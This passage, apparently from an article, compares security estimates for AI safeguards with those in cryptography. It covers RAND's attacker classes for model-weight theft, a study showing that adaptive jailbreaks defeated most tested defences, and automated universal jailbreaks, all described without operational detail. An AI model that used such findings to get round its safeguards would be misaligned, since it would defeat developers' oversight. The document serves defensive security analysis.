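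Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not cover harms an attacker could cause within days, and they call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. In the example, the result is proportional to the share of people who would persist for 45 days, which nobody knows how to measure. The argument also would not work for open-weight models, because the developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

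### Attackers with a budget

An attacker who steals a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run the model without the company's filters or account bans. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five classes of attacker for this threat in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

| Class | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
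| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-level organisations, in standard operations | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable of these, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The largest budget is a million times the smallest, or about 20 bits more. At Bitcoin miners' costs, $1 billion pays for about 2⁹¹ hashes. If testing a key costs the same as a hash, even the strongest class has one chance in 2³⁷ of finding a particular AES-128 key by trying keys.

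Nobody can calculate such a probability for the theft of model weights. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive is a co-author, the RAND team instead identified 38 ways to steal them and estimated which classes of attacker could carry out each one. The team also defined five security levels, each a set of measures for stopping the corresponding class. Like a concrete security theorem, the classes specify the attacker's resources, but experts still have to judge the chance of success. Money is also a poor measure of this threat, because one careless employee could let in an attacker with a tiny budget.

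RAND has since applied the same classes to the know-how behind AI models. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of that know-how.

### Could the estimates collapse overnight?

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the effort needed to break a system. A 2025 study by Nasr and others, cited by Ehghaghi and colleagues, examined 12 defences that had reported almost no successful attacks. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program can find attacks, the number of hours an expert would need is a poor measure of a system's strength.

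Cryptographic estimates have the same weakness, as the attacks on SIKE and HAWK showed, but they usually leave a much larger margin. HAWK-512 lost 42 bits of estimated security, and breaking it would still take 2¹⁰⁸ gates. An attack that takes an expert seven hours would take 13 minutes if it became five bits, or 32 times, easier.

AI companies have one advantage over cipher designers. They can change the safeguards on a model they host within days, and a jailbreak that no longer works is useless. An eavesdropper who has recorded encrypted messages, by contrast, can wait decades for a better attack. An estimate of the cost of attacking a hosted model therefore has to hold only until the next fix, provided the company notices the attack. The company still cannot take back answers the model has already given.
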